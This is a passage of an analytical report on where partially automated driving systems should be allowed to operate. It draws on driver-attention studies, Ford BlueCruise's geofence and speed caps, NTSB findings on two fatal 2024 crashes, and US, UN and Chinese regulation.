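Drivers also reported little workload on longer motorway drives. In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine people with advanced driver training used Autopilot on English motorways, following another car for two drives of about 32 minutes each. Average reported workload was 21% after the first drive and 16% after the second, and average heart rate fell from 71 to 66 beats a minute. The researchers thought participants were getting used to the experiment and the technology.

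In one of the drives, participants also had to press a button for each bridge they passed under, about 1.5 a minute. They detected 88% of the bridges on average, although one person detected only 47%. The task made almost no difference to the workload they felt.

These results suggest that supervising on a motorway doesn't feel demanding, but they don't show that people do it well. The study had no manual drive for comparison, and the researchers considered nine people too few for significance tests. The participants were expert drivers with a safety driver beside them, and following another car left them fewer decisions to make.

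The moments when participants took over are more useful for setting a limit on where automation may be used. Participants took over 13 times in about nine and a half hours of driving. In six cases, Autopilot had failed to anticipate a vehicle moving in ahead, and in two it followed the wrong line at an exit. The safety driver also twice had to tell participants to take over, both times where two motorways merge.

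Making automation unavailable at major interchanges might therefore prevent many of the failures while still allowing it on most of the motorway. But the driver would have to take back control at each of these interchanges, and where they are close together, the driver would keep switching between driving and supervising.

### Supervising on city streets

Drivers have more to check on city streets, and the automation's decisions are harder there. *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (Kim, Revell and Langdon, 2023) compared three Level 2 cars on motorways and in cities. Drivers reported higher workload in cities than on motorways, and with automation than without it. Only eight people took part, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the rough count of junctions.

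Some systems now handle much more of a city trip. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions on the way to a destination. The driver has to watch the road, understand what the car is doing, and take over instantly if it hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. At a junction, the driver must therefore judge the traffic and also predict what the software will do.

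Users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described sudden braking, hesitation at junctions and slow acceleration that forced them to take over quickly. One said drivers have to be "alert in a different way", and others compared the job to supervising another driver. These accounts help explain why supervising the car in a city can be demanding. But interviewees can only describe the failures they noticed, so their accounts can't show how many failures people miss.

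A busy environment may not prevent complacency either. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers, about three-quarters of whom drove mainly in cities, and found that over-reliance was common. But the interviews covered systems ranging from parking cameras to lane centring, so they provide little evidence about how closely people supervise partial automation.

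### Leaving the choice to drivers

Drivers already decide where to use automation, and they partly avoid using it in difficult conditions. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people drove a simulated route through a town and along a motorway six times. Whenever they wanted, they could switch on or off adaptive cruise control, which is only Level 1 automation.

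The simplest version of the route had 37 other vehicles, and the most complex had 80 vehicles and three sets of roadworks. Participants used the cruise control for 52 to 53% of their driving time in the simplest version and 42 to 43% in the most complex. In half the drives, they had to answer spoken sums such as 83 + 42. They found it harder to drive safely while doing the sums, but used the cruise control just as much.

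Participants adjusted their use of the cruise control modestly to the road, but not to how distracted they were. The adjustment to the road may have been an artifact of the setup. When the cruise control was on, participants had to press a button before the brake pedal would work, which could have discouraged them from using the cruise control in traffic. The experiment measured use but not whether participants noticed failures, so it can't show whether they made good choices.

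Drivers may also choose badly because they misunderstand the system. The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do. A driver who thinks the car can handle a city junction has little reason to switch the automation off there.

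### The problem with easy roads

The most serious objection to limiting automation to easy roads is that drivers have the least reason to pay attention there. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) attributes poorer performance under automation to the underload of passive monitoring. If that is right, drivers with a lower load could still fail to notice a van, because they aren't looking rather than because they are too busy.

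The billboard experiment by Jalal Eddine and colleagues supports this. While a billboard was visible, participants looked at the road and mirrors 65% of the time when driving manually and 42% of the time with the automation on. Because a billboard was in view, these figures probably exaggerate how much people look away in general. An earlier study by Morando and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found a smaller drop in time spent looking at the road, from 76% to 64%.

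Easy roads may also encourage bad habits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist. Drivers in one group were often distracted and took their hands off the wheel throughout the trial. The researchers suggested that these drivers might have become distracted so early because they drove so much on roads where the system worked well.

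Stapel and colleagues' results are somewhat more reassuring. Participants felt sleepier on the quiet motorway, by almost one point on a nine-point scale, but automation did not make them significantly sleepier. This suggests that the road itself caused some of the sleepiness, which driving by hand would not have prevented. However, ten minutes of automation with an instructor in the car is a weak test of boredom. According to Halin and colleagues, Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving in a meta-analysis, but suggested that workload may fall with experience or on long drives.

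Even if attention is worse on easy roads, the limit could still make driving safer, because safety also depends on how often the automation fails:

missed failures = number of failures × share that the driver misses

Suppose automation fails five times in 1,000 hours on a quiet motorway and 200 times in 1,000 hours on city streets. If drivers miss 40% of the motorway failures and 10% of the city ones, they will miss two on the motorway and 20 in the city. The city is worse in the number of missed failures, although drivers there are only a quarter as likely to miss each one.

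The comparison changes again when speed is included. A car at 110 km/h has about 13 times the kinetic energy of one at 30 km/h. If harm rose in proportion to energy, two missed failures on the motorway would do somewhat more harm than 20 in the city. Real harm isn't proportional to energy, particularly when a car hits a pedestrian, but the example shows why neither a low workload nor a low failure rate is enough to make a road suitable.

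### Looking for a middle range

Perhaps automation should be available where drivers have enough to do to stay attentive but not too much to check. This is near the top of the upside-down U, where Stapel and colleagues expect changes in demand to have little effect on performance. Such a middle range is plausible, but their study compared only two roads and didn't measure how many hazards participants missed.

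Comparing results from different experiments might seem to reveal the range:

| Experiment | Things to check a minute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Heikoop and colleagues | 1.5 bridges | 88% of bridges detected |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 10 to 15 parked cars | Almost 99% of cars judged correctly |
| Mishler and Chen, no questions | 30 oncoming vehicles | 94.5% of hazards detected |
| Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2019 | 15 or 30 stopped cars | At best, about 88% of hazards detected in the first ten minutes |

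Performance in the first three experiments is best at the middle rate, but this is weak evidence for the upside-down U because the tasks differ so much. Heikoop's participants were on a real motorway and had good reason to put safe driving ahead of counting bridges. Mishler and Chen's participants had five seconds to respond to each hazard, while those in the 2019 experiment saw each car for a third of a second. These last two experiments had different results at 30 events a minute, so the rate alone is a poor guide to performance.

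None of these experiments locates the middle range. Finding its lower end would require particularly large experiments, because failures on a quiet road have to be rare. If each participant met only one failure in an hour's drive and the true detection rate were 80%, an estimate from 100 participants would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Each additional road or level of traffic would require another 100 participants for the same precision.

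The range may also differ between people and change during a trip. A motorway that an experienced owner finds dull might be demanding for a newcomer, and a load that keeps someone alert for ten minutes could exhaust them over two hours. For now, there is a better case for excluding complicated junctions and poor visibility than for requiring a minimum amount of traffic. Complicated junctions give drivers more to check and poor visibility gives them less time to respond, whereas adding traffic to keep them alert would also add hazards they could miss.

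## How limits on use are set and enforced

A carmaker can confine partial automation to suitable roads and speeds by programming the software not to switch on elsewhere. Several do this for hands-free driving, but many systems still work on almost any road with clear lane markings, and US regulators leave the choice to the manufacturer. Even strict limits don't ensure that drivers watch the road. In 2024, two cars using hands-free automation on approved motorways hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, and three people died.

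### How a car enforces a limit

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in detail how Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, controls where drivers can use it.

The main tool is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. The car finds its position on the map by satellite, and the feature stays off unless the road is approved. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only in what Ford calls Blue Zones. These are motorway-type roads with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, for which Ford has detailed maps and whose lanes and curves fall within set limits.

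A stored map doesn't show whether the lane markings have worn away since the last survey, so the car also checks conditions with its sensors. BlueCruise has to detect markings on both sides of the lane, and the car has to be centred between them. The driver has to be looking ahead and, when switching the system on, applying some force to the steering wheel. If any of these conditions is not met, the system does not engage.

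Some systems also have weather limits. A car can apply one without measuring rain, because rain that hides the lane markings from the camera will interrupt the automated steering. But this check depends on what the camera can see, which may differ from what the driver can see.

Speed caps are simple to enforce, but it is harder to choose the right speed. Four thresholds mattered in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes:

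| Speed | What changes above it |
|---|---|
| 50 mph | Automatic emergency braking no longer detects pedestrians and cyclists |
| 65 mph | Adaptive cruise control no longer slows for stationary vehicles |
| 80 mph | BlueCruise switches from hands-free to hands-required mode |
| 113 mph | Drivers can't set a higher cruising speed, even with their hands on the wheel |

Ford caps hands-free driving at 15 mph above the speed at which its cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. Ford told the NTSB that it set the cruise control's threshold lower to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, and braking hard when there is no obstacle endangers the traffic behind.

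That concern is reasonable, but it leaves the driver almost entirely responsible for avoiding a broken-down car on a fast road. Emergency braking can still respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but it requires very high confidence that the hazard is real. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence at high speed and at night. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph threshold.

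Capping hands-free driving at 65 mph would close this gap, but trips would take longer. A 60-mile stretch would take 55 minutes, compared with 45 minutes at 80 mph, and the car would be slower than much of the traffic around it.

### Leaving the approved zone

A geofenced system also needs a safe way to return steering to the driver when the car leaves the permitted area. At the end of a Blue Zone, BlueCruise can switch to hands-required mode, so the driver has to hold the wheel but doesn't immediately have to do all the steering. The San Antonio driver's car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode twice in a ten-minute period before his crash. Both times, the dashboard displayed a message to hold the wheel, and the car detected his hands within two seconds.

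A disengagement warning works only if the driver notices it. In an early Ford trial that used General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison, 80% of participants missed critical warnings when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford says it improved the displays and the wording of alerts before launching BlueCruise.

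Boundaries set on a map let the car warn the driver in advance. It could announce the end of a zone a mile ahead and avoid ending it in the middle of a busy merge. If road markings disappear suddenly, the car can only tell the driver afterwards.

Exits are difficult because the driver changes speed, lane and driving mode at about the same time. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes a crash in which a couple's Ford pickup left the road near Toledo, Ohio, and overturned. One of them, a Ford engineer, told the company that they had been using BlueCruise. By their account, the truck accelerated when the driver tapped the brakes to slow for an exit ramp. This is only the couple's account, so it doesn't establish what the software did.

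### Mapped motorways or most roads

BlueCruise combines two policies in one car, which makes them easy to compare:

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Blue Zones only | Any type, if the lane is suitable |
| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| How the car checks the driver | Gaze | Gaze and force on the steering wheel |

When a driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the automated mode with the higher speed cap and prompts the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A driver who leaves the approved motorway can often keep using automated steering on the next road. The geofence therefore restricts where drivers may take their hands off the wheel much more than it restricts where they supervise the automation.

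Ford says the hands-free mode covers 97% of US and Canadian highways without junctions or traffic lights, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson (2026). Auto motor und sport's *Start in Europa geplant* reports that the Blue Zones cover about 95% of the motorway network in the European countries where Ford offers the mode, with a speed cap of 130 km/h. Limiting the mode to such roads excludes crossing traffic, which removes much of what a driver would have to check, but the road limit doesn't account for crowded interchanges, darkness or fog.

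Tesla leaves drivers more choice about where to use its automation. According to its manuals, Autopilot's steering feature is meant for motorway-type roads, but drivers have long been able to switch it on elsewhere. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, is also meant for city streets, so a geofence would limit it much less unless Tesla excluded particular junctions or conditions.

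One argument against strict geofences is that lane-keeping might prevent crashes on country roads, where a car can drift into oncoming traffic. But this argument depends on drivers recognising which roads the system can't handle, and carmakers know far more about that than their customers do.

### The American argument since 2017

The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, makes the rules. The two agencies have disagreed about limits on use for years.

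The dispute goes back to a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S with Autopilot on drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to handle crossing traffic, but the car let him use it on a road with junctions. The NTSB found that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

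In 2017, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers build in safeguards to stop drivers from using partial automation in conditions for which it wasn't designed. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards, but NHTSA said it had no plans to do so. Tesla held that such limits don't apply at Level 2, because the driver decides where the system is suitable.

Tesla's argument fits SAE International's definitions, which leave that decision to the driver. But the definitions assign responsibility and don't show that drivers choose well. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

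In 2017, the NTSB also asked the six companies for a better way to check on drivers than measuring force on the steering wheel. It now rates five responses acceptable and one unacceptable. Ford received neither recommendation because it didn't sell Level 2 cars in 2017. Its BlueCruise system later included both a geofence and a camera.

NHTSA has mostly acted through recalls and investigations, which deal with one manufacturer at a time and usually follow crashes. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2 million cars for an Autopilot update that added warnings and checks on the driver but did not confine Autopilot to motorways. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had since crashed.

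NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2024, it opened a case on about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A year later, it opened another on 2.88 million cars after drivers reported that the system had run red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

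The visibility case is more relevant to limits on use, because a car that could detect fog or glare could prevent the system from engaging in those conditions. In the red-light case, the system was on the kind of street it was meant for and, if the reports are right, made mistakes there. A tighter limit would help only if it excluded junctions with traffic lights altogether.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

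The two BlueCruise crashes happened within the limits Ford had set. The first was at 9:48 p.m. on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit, traffic was sparse, and the speed limit was 70 mph. A 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in the centre lane, with his Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode, and was following directions to a charging station.

A Honda CR-V was stopped in the Ford's lane. NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes impairment. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and moved quickly into the right-hand lane. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered first. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

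The driver-monitoring camera showed that he switched between looking at the central screen and the windscreen in the last five seconds. His glances at the screen lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds each, and his three glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds. The car covered about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he was looking ahead for at most about 13 metres of that distance. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

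BlueCruise warned the driver twice, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. But in the final five seconds, the monitoring software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The system warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five uninterrupted seconds, but a glance back of just 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning.

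The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP's test for short distractions would probably have flagged him, since it adds up glances away from the road and resets the count only after the driver looks at the road for two full seconds.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E in hands-free mode on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was in a long-term work zone, where the posted speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. No construction workers were present.

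A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Just before the Ford arrived, another car swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Prius's driver was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver was getting out. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

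The driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. An image from the monitoring camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, but the software recorded her, with high confidence, as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds.

Investigators recreated her position in a similar car to see how this could happen. The camera sat on the steering column and faced the driver, so it couldn't see a phone held above it. When the test driver looked at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

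The car's combined camera and radar system also performed poorly. It first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the crash, when the vehicle was about 15 metres away. The detection had a confidence score of zero on a scale from zero to five, and emergency braking required a five.

The limits on BlueCruise did not prevent the car from speeding. BlueCruise kept working in the narrowed lanes because they were still wide enough for a Blue Zone. Ford's map had the old limit of 55 mph. The car also had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the speed, but drivers didn't have to use it with BlueCruise. NTSB inferred that it was off, because even its most permissive setting allows only 20 mph above the limit it detects.

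That setting would still have let her drive at 65 mph past a 45 mph sign. A car has about 2.1 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 45 mph, and about 2.6 times as much at 72.4 mph. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs roughly 65 metres to stop from 72.4 mph and 25 metres from 45 mph, not counting reaction time. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

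### Limits and monitoring, but not overload

These crashes are a good argument for tighter speed limits and better monitoring, but they don't show that supervising the automation overloads drivers, because one driver was looking at a screen and the other was impaired and probably looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation, which is closer to complacency than to overload.

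The timing of the crashes doesn't fit gradual exhaustion well either. The San Antonio crash happened in the 26th minute after the driver started the car, on a road with little traffic. The Philadelphia crash happened in the 16th minute, and the final spell of hands-free driving had lasted 86 seconds.

The automation's contribution to the two crashes is also hard to determine. An impaired driver with a phone might have crashed while steering by hand, and people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. NTSB cites several studies in which drivers were more likely to do tasks other than driving when Level 2 automation was on. Overreliance is therefore a plausible explanation, but two crashes can't show what these drivers would have done without the automation.

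The geofence worked as Ford intended in both cases, since both roads were Blue Zones and neither car exceeded the 80 mph cap. A lower cap might have helped in San Antonio, because at 65 mph or less the car's cruise control could have slowed for the Honda if the sensors had recognised it. Disabling hands-free mode in work zones would have required the Philadelphia driver to put her hands on the wheel, but she was not fit to drive.

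### Recommendations and replies

NTSB made six new recommendations. In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the recipients to reply within 90 days:

| To | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can do |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes |
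| NHTSA | Require cars to record what the automation did before a crash |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell a phone from the road |
| Ford | Improve its own driver monitoring in the same ways |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and set tighter speed tolerances |

Drivers of Ford's cars could switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but a system that depends on the driver's attention shouldn't let the driver switch off emergency braking, which is the backup.

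The NTSB praised Ford's geofence but criticised the company for allowing hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits. To address this, it proposed that how far above the speed limit drivers can set the cruise control should depend on "traffic and highway complexity". It did not ask Ford to exclude whole categories of road or to limit how long people supervise the system.

Ford replied on the day of the hearing that it would seriously consider the recommendations. The company also pointed out that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is true but doesn't answer the main criticism, which was about the design. A monitoring system that resets after 0.2 seconds can miss a distracted driver even when it works as designed.

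NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three investigations into BlueCruise under way, according to Shepardson. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated software.

### Rules outside the United States

Countries that apply UN Regulation No 171 approve Level 2 systems before manufacturers can sell them, whereas US regulators intervene afterwards. Under the regulation, the manufacturer proposes "system boundaries", measurable limits within which the system is meant to assist the driver, and these become part of the approval.

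In January 2026, a UN meeting in Geneva agreed rules that would let partially automated systems start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's separate approval, according to Vezess, a Hungarian motoring site. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but would have to hold it elsewhere, and they would remain responsible on all roads. A change to a UN regulation takes effect only after WP.29 has voted for it and countries have had time to object.

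Like Blue Zones, the hands-free part allows more freedom on simpler roads. But to override the car's decision to overtake, a driver has to notice the manoeuvre, judge the gap and intervene, perhaps starting with their hands in their lap.

China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2, will take effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 draft had separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. Separating them is sensible because a system that turns at city junctions needs different tests from one that follows a motorway lane.

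US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a Stay in Your Lane Act, which would require manufacturers to define where their automated vehicles can operate safely and keep them there. If passed, it would create a legal requirement similar to the NTSB's 2017 recommendation. Its effect on drivers of partially automated vehicles would depend on whether the final wording covers cars that a person must supervise.

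### Whether limits reduce crashes

There is no good direct evidence that geofences or speed caps for partial automation reduce crashes. Vezess reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has found no clear evidence that partial automation itself reduces them. Emergency braking helps, but adding adaptive cruise control and lane centring brings no significant further improvement.

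Such comparisons are difficult because cars with partial automation are often newer and more expensive, with better headlights and brakes, and their owners may drive differently. Researchers can check for this by comparing crashes on slow streets where drivers rarely switch the automation on. If the cars with automation crash less often there too, something other than the automation probably explains the difference. Researchers also often know only that a car has the feature, not whether it was on.

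Ford says its system has covered more than half a billion miles and is safer than driving unassisted "if drivers pay attention". That condition excludes the main risk, which is that drivers may not pay attention. Since 2021, Ford has reported 32 crashes to regulators in which its automation may have been on, three of them fatal, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Half a billion miles is also too few to show whether BlueCruise changes the risk of death. If ordinary driving on the same motorways caused 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, half a billion miles would bring three deaths on average. If BlueCruise also had three, its true average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from less than one to almost nine, so it might be several times safer or several times more dangerous than ordinary driving.

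NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some Level 2 crashes and that manufacturers differ in how they find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB called. A company whose cars automatically send it more data may therefore report more crashes without having had more.

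Ford's geofenced system is hard to compare with Tesla's more widely available ones. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported on three more filings related to deaths and on how little the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Without the miles driven on each type of road, a longer list of Tesla crashes can't show that the missing geofence is to blame.

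Surveys suggest that a geofence doesn't prevent overconfidence. In an IIHS study cited by NTSB, the share of owners who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes. The share was highest among owners of General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped roads. They may have trusted it because it works well there, or because it lets them take their hands off the wheel.

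Other design choices may matter as much. The NTSB also cites research by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. In a study by Fuchs and colleagues, drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them share the steering, although the car then kept less precisely to the centre of the lane.

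A manufacturer's software update that switched off automation on certain roads could provide a better test. Researchers could compare crashes in the same cars before and after the update, with similar cars that kept the feature as a control group. They would also have to count crashes in manual driving, in case the limit only moved crashes from one mode to the other.

### Rules based on the driver's load

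The rules described here refer to roads, speeds, lane markings and where the driver is looking, all of which a car can measure. None of them bases a limit on how much a driver can supervise. No regulator appears to require a manufacturer to show that ordinary drivers can still spot failures after an hour on the roads where its system works.

NTSB criticized BlueCruise for neither lowering its speed tolerance nor requiring more attention from the driver in the Philadelphia work zone, where narrow lanes, limited shoulders and construction signs made driving more complex. A car that did both would be adjusting to the difficulty of the road, and it already has most of the information it would need.

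Even then, the adjustment would depend on someone judging which roads are complex, and demanding more attention would not help a driver who is already overloaded.
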